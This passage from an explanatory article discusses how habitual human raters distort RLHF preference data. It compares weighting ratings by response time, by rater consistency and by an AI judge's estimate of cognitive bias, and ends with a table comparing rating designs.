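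Response times from real rating work are also much messier than those assumed in the model. Kaufmann and colleagues used response times from MultiPref, a dataset of AI answers compared by 227 crowdworkers, to train a reward model to give bigger score differences to pairs that a rater had judged faster. It scored 47.2% on the benchmark, compared with 52.6% for an ordinary reward model and 47.7% for one trained with random numbers in place of times.

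Response time mostly reflected how much raters had to read. Its correlation with text length was typically 0.47 for individual raters, while its overall correlation with agreement among raters, the team's best available measure of a clear preference, was only −0.05. The raters also had to score several qualities and justify their choices, which probably obscured how long they took to decide. Asking for written reasons may therefore make response time less useful, so an employer might have to choose between the two. The researchers also suggest that some consistently fast raters did poor work, and that the method wrongly counted their speed as a sign of conviction.

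Response time seems more useful for choosing what to examine than for weighting answers. If a rater is fast and right on seeded pairs in which the shorter answer is better, her speed probably reflects skill. If she is fast and wrong on those pairs but right when she has to slow down, habit is a better explanation. Response times that barely vary with an item's difficulty, after allowing for its length, would also suggest habit, as they would for approvers.

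### Giving doubtful ratings less weight

Developers can keep every rating but give the doubtful ones less weight in training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests multiplying each rater's contribution by a reliability score, based on how consistent her answers are over time, across different wordings and when the order of options changes. The score could be the average of these three measures or the lowest of them. A rater who scores 0.9 on two measures and 0.3 on the third would get 0.7 if the measures are averaged and 0.3 if the lowest is used.

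With such weights, a stable habit can decide the outcome. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better, and 30% of raters always pick the longer one. The other 70% deliberate and choose correctly 75% of the time, so the shorter answer wins with 52.5% of the votes. By the formula for repeated choices, the deliberating raters make the same choice twice 62.5% of the time, and the habitual ones 100% of the time. If the developer uses these figures as weights, the shorter answer's share falls to 44%, so the worse answer wins.

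Weighting answers by each rater's estimated reliability can also penalise new raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated the reliability of raters in MultiPref and found that most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The very low scores belonged mainly to people who had judged too few items for a stable estimate. A developer who gave less weight to low-scoring raters might therefore be discounting people who had not had time to form a habit.

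Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead adjust the weight of each judgement. Their method uses a parameter β that the standard reward-model formula usually fixes at 1:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

Here β measures how closely a choice is assumed to follow the rater's real preference. (It isn't the training pressure that β stood for earlier.) An AI judge examines the chosen answer and estimates the probability *D* that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The method then sets:

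β = σ(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ sets how much suspicion it takes to lower the weight, and *k* sets how sharply the weight falls. If θ is 0.5 and *k* is 10, a choice with a *D* of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a *D* of 0.8 gets 0.05.

Changing β for each judgement can reverse which answer the reward model scores higher, but lowering it equally for all judgements can't. Suppose three quarters of the ratings favour a biased answer. The reward model will still score the better answer higher if the ratings that favour it have a β more than three times as large as the others. The values above differ by a factor of about 20, which is more than enough. If the judge is less sure and gives a *D* of 0.45 to one group of ratings and 0.55 to the other, the factor is only 1.6 and the reward model scores the biased answer higher.

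The team tested the method on questions designed to provoke well-known errors of reasoning, such as the gambler's fallacy. It simulated the ratings instead of collecting them from people, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, a language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training. After ordinary training on the simulated ratings, that figure was about 2%. With the adjusted weights, it was 67.6%.

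The improvement depended heavily on the judge. The method's advantage over ordinary training was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, but at most 1 point for the four types on which the judge did little better than chance. Since most of the simulated ratings were wrong, much of the useful information must have come from the judge. The experiment compared the method only with fixed and random weights, so it doesn't show how much the ratings added to the judge's verdicts.

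Habit would be harder for such a judge to detect than the gambler's fallacy. A choice of the longer answer looks the same whether or not the rater deliberated, so the judge can only assess whether that answer was better. Some AI judges also tend to choose longer answers, as GPT-4o did in *LFQA-HP-1M*, and a judge with that bias would leave the habitual ratings at full weight. Information about the rater, such as her results on seeded pairs, might improve the estimate, but no one appears to have tried this.

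Overruling what people say they prefer also risks being paternalistic. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but argue that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have shown that people reason badly. In an online discussion of their work on fact-checking, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues favour incentives for reflective thinking over snap judgements. A commenter replied that snap judgements may be an important part of being human.

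That objection has some force for matters of taste, such as which poem is more moving, but less against correcting a habit, because a habitual choice doesn't depend on what the person currently values. Developers could show raters a sample of their down-weighted choices and give them time to reconsider. If raters mostly stand by those choices, the judge is probably overruling real preferences.

### Comparing the designs

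| Design | How it might counter habit | Evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing AI advice | Requires a judgement of one's own | Mixed; less over-reliance in one experiment, no gain in overall accuracy | Extra time; people find it more complex |
| Written reasons | Require attention to the particular item | No direct test against habit | Raters can reuse stock phrases; obscures response time |
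| Rotating checklist | Prompts checks that wouldn't come to mind | No direct test against habit | Faults not on the list go unchecked |
| Quoted evidence from an AI | Makes checking easier | Helped new fact-checkers, but not practised ones | Building and updating the assistant |
| AI reasoning and verdict | Points out missed errors | Helped when the AI was right, harmed when it was wrong | Raters may defer out of habit |
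| Debate between AIs | Presents the case against the usual answer | No benefit in the fact-checking study | More to read |
| Sending people only uncertain items | Removes many easy, repetitive items | Raised fact-checking accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% | Nobody reviews the AI's confident errors |
| "Can't tell" and confidence ratings | Reduce the influence of near-ties | Strong preferences are more repeatable; little gain in training | Habitual choices may feel certain |
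| Weighting by response time | None, if fast choices count more | Worked in simulations, failed on real ratings | Can amplify habit |
| Weighting by consistency | None, if the habit is stable | Raters do differ in consistency | Can favour habitual raters over careful ones |
| Weighting by an AI's estimate of bias | Discounts choices that look biased | Large gains with simulated ratings | Depends on the AI judge; may overrule real preferences |
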